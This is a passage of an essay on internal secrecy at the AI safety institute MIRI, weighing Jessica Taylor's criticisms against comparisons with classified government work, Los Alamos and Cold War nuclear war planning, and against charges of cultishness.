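Taylor thinks the rules also made researchers suspicious of one another, because withholding information from colleagues makes most sense if those colleagues have bad motives. A commenter on her first post gave the standard reply from information security, which is that need-to-know rules assume anyone may slip and do not divide people into the trustworthy and the untrustworthy. This is a reasonable answer, but it can prevent suspicion only if managers explain it to their staff.

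### The comparison with cleared work

Several readers thought it absurd or harmful for colleagues to keep secrets from each other. One commenter replied that this was normal at certain government agencies and military contractors. Even in a small group, need-to-know rules may bar people from admitting that a project exists or mentioning two ordinary words together. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they ask someone more senior who knows. The commenter did not know how MIRI had applied its rules, and thought them reasonable only if MIRI had applied them properly.

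Taylor answered that the rule against asking hid much less than a classified programme does. It hid only who had a secret project, and nobody could work out anything important about AI from that. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying which one. She thought this would have been better in every way. She inferred that the stricter rule had another purpose, such as controlling people by isolating them, though perhaps no individual intended this.

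Taylor's alternative has a drawback. If only people with secrets refuse to answer, refusing reveals that they have one, so a rule that hides who has a secret must also silence people who have none. The CIA does something similar when it will "neither confirm nor deny" that a record exists. Names can also be informative, as their absence from the wartime physics journals was. At a small institute where everyone knows everyone else's speciality, a list of the people on a project might suggest its subject.

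But hiding the names makes it harder for colleagues to compare their work. Suppose three of an institute's ten researchers share a secret project. The ten researchers form 45 pairs. If nobody may ask what anyone else is doing, only the three pairs within the secret project can compare their work directly, and the other 42 depend on an executive to notice that their projects overlap. Under Taylor's alternative, the seven researchers with open projects can also talk freely, which adds 21 pairs. In the remaining 21 pairs, the person with the open project can still describe it.

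Conjecture later chose a rule much like Taylor's alternative, letting employees say they worked on secret projects. Conjecture was at least as worried about leaks as MIRI, so the ban on asking was probably unnecessary.

Even an unnecessary secrecy rule is poor evidence that someone wanted to control people. Soares recalled trying to stop researchers from endlessly debating privacy so that they could get back to work. Another commenter had the impression that many researchers liked the secrecy because staying silent was easier than tracking exactly what they could say. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory, but most researchers could still have liked it.

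The commenter was right that governments often hide the content of a project from the person at the next desk. The bigger difference between cleared work and what Taylor describes is how much the secrecy covers. The government's written guides and markings are often faulty, but they leave people free to discuss a great deal. Taylor reports that people told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI in the abstract, without even mentioning new algorithms. If so, she had to consider whether she might endanger the world before almost any conversation about her field.

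Both systems give people someone to ask about secrecy. At MIRI this was Soares, who also ran the organisation and judged Taylor's research, so telling him that the secrecy was excessive would be awkward. A government employee can usually ask a security officer who does not direct the research, and can take a dispute to a panel outside the agency, though hardly anyone does.

Many people with clearances also go home to family and friends who have nothing to do with the secret. Taylor socialized mostly within the community around MIRI and CFAR, and one of her important friends was a housemate who shared its interest in psychological self-improvement. But the colleague who had overlapped with her stayed close to family and to friends from social dancing.

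Classified workplaces, however, are a poor model for looking after staff. A commenter who had done classified work at an American company believed that employees had to report financial or mental-health problems to the security office, and could lose their clearance and sometimes their job as a result. Such a requirement gives people a reason to hide these problems until they become serious. Federal rules forbid officials from counting counselling by itself against someone who needs a clearance, but employees may not trust them. An AI safety organisation has no clearances to revoke, so it could more easily offer staff someone to confide in.

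### Secrecy outside, openness inside

Another commenter accepted that MIRI should keep dangerous ideas from the public but thought it should let its own researchers talk freely with each other. The commenter argued that these researchers presumably understood the danger and needed to think as productively as possible to stay ahead of a much larger field. MIRI had reported that its researchers thought more freely in private, but this would not help a colleague who was left out of the discussion.

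Wartime Los Alamos tried something similar. Scientists with white badges could discuss the whole project, and Robert Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium for them, although General Groves favoured stricter compartmentalisation. This helped people in different divisions solve one another's problems, but it also let Klaus Fuchs learn a great deal that he passed to the Soviet Union. A small organisation that mainly fears careless talk has less reason than an army to worry about spies.

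It is hard to tell whether secrecy between colleagues damaged MIRI's research. Taylor said in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the discussion under her follow-up, that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She acknowledged that disillusionment may have made her exaggerate the change. Another participant also thought MIRI lost something important around 2017. Neither had seen all the private work, and Soares, who knew much more about it, could not say why its main project failed.

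### What compartments cost the United States

Governments have also suffered from keeping secrets from their own officials. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an essay from early 2018, argues that secrecy inside the American government led to bad nuclear planning. It relies mainly on the historian David Rosenberg's 1983 article on the origins of overkill and on *Danger and Survival*, a 1988 history by McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser.

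President Truman had no official count of the nuclear stockpile for at most the first 20 months after the war. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told him the figure in April 1947. The essay's claim that Truman and his senior officials outside the Commission did not know the stockpile's size as it grew therefore seems too sweeping in his case. Even so, the gap is remarkable, because his government was then negotiating over international control of atomic weapons and planning for a possible war. The stockpile was also tiny, and people who did not know this could easily overestimate what the United States could do.

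The essay's second example is the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would have carried out most of a nuclear attack. Its planners in the 1950s did not coordinate with others, ignored many known effects of nuclear weapons and had no stated war aims by which to judge how much destruction was enough. The arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons to 18,000 by 1960, and the essay puts its explosive power at up to 27,000 megatons. Declassified government figures for 1960 are about 18,600 weapons and 20,500 megatons, so the essay's count is about right but its upper estimate of explosive power is too high.

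Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, saw problems with plans to destroy Soviet forces before they could be used. The essay argues that the Strategic Air Command could dismiss the analysts' criticism because it did not share its intelligence with them. The command therefore did not have to test its confidence by arguing with people who had the same information.

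Some people with access to the war plans did see their faults and criticise them. The essay's own evidence for the planners' failings is a 1957 letter from an Atomic Energy Commission official to the commission's chairman. In November 1960 President Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, who had worked on implosion at Los Alamos, to examine the new joint war plan. Kistiakowsky reported that it called for far more destruction than necessary, and Eisenhower was alarmed. But few people had access, and by then the weapons already existed.

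In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor draws a harsher lesson from Daniel Ellsberg's later book about his work on nuclear planning. By her summary, the only American war plan would have devastated China whether or not China had attacked, and the Air Force deliberately misled Kennedy about it. Many people must have known parts of this, yet Ellsberg was the only major whistleblower, and he waited decades to publish. Taylor concludes that people commonly went along with the plans. People who see only part of a plan may also not realise what they are going along with.

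The essay argues that governments should still compartmentalise secrets, but by task instead of by agency or branch of the armed forces. It also argues that anyone trusted to plan a war must have the information needed to plan it well. Finally, it urges that people inside a secure group press their ideas on one another and that the group define clearly what is secret.

The comparison with MIRI is imperfect because in Washington information failed to reach senior decision-makers, whereas at MIRI the executive could see across the projects but the researchers could not. The dispute between RAND and the Strategic Air Command is more relevant, because it shows how someone with private information can dismiss an informed critic. MIRI's mistakes would also have done much less harm, since it had no weapons and its staff could leave.

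### Charges of insularity and cultishness

When Taylor joined MIRI in 2015, people were already worried that it was a "cult". Its unusual beliefs included the idea that the future of the world depended on a small number of people, many of them its own members. The secrecy of 2017 made the worry harder to answer, because outsiders could no longer examine much of the research that might have justified this belief.

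A friend told Taylor that the rule against asking was a standard way for cults to stop victims from talking to one another. One of her critics objected that cults do this to stop members from comparing notes about abuse, whereas MIRI's rule concerned research projects. Taylor replied that some of MIRI's research was on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, so discussing that research was one way to discuss whether the secrecy was wise. This reply is weak because researchers could have debated the policy without describing their projects, and Taylor herself had complained about it.

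Taylor's stronger argument was that leaders also discouraged researchers from talking to a prominent critic of MIRI. An organisation that only wants to protect technical secrets has no need to do this if its staff keep them. Soares was confident that he had never told anyone not to talk to someone else, though he might have said he had little intellectual respect for the critic. Taylor then acknowledged that she had heard about one of Soares's supposed complaints second-hand.

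Taylor's first post responded to a former member's account of Leverage Research, another organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area. She thought that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. A commenter who had talked to many people about Leverage thought that its secrecy had been far more extreme than MIRI's and CFAR's and had also served to protect its reputation, but that some of MIRI's leaders had underestimated the drawbacks of their own secrecy. Taylor thought that the details of each case matter more than the label "cult", and that ordinary companies often harm their employees too.

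In March 2023 Bloomberg published an article, reproduced in the forum post *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg News*, that presented Taylor's experience as typical of a subculture whose members often lived together, pushed at the limits of social norms and called outsiders "normies". It also repeated her view that the job had blurred the line between nightmare scenarios and real life. None of this depends on MIRI having kept research secret, but when an organisation tells the public little about its work, people are left to judge it by such accounts.

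Some facts about MIRI's case also weaken the charge. MIRI published its general reasons for secrecy in 2018 and allowed exceptions. Taylor says nobody pressured her to sign a nondisclosure agreement when she worked there. She was able to criticise the institute at length, and Soares and others answered her in public. She also wrote that working there had probably been good for her career. The charge is more persuasive where researchers could not tell what the rule covered, or where the reason for keeping a particular result secret was also secret, because they then had to rely on their leaders' authority.

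An organisation could remove much of the ambiguity by stating in writing that its secrecy rules never cover how it treats its staff or whether the secrecy is justified. In the United States, federal labour law already protects most private-sector employees who discuss their working conditions with one another.
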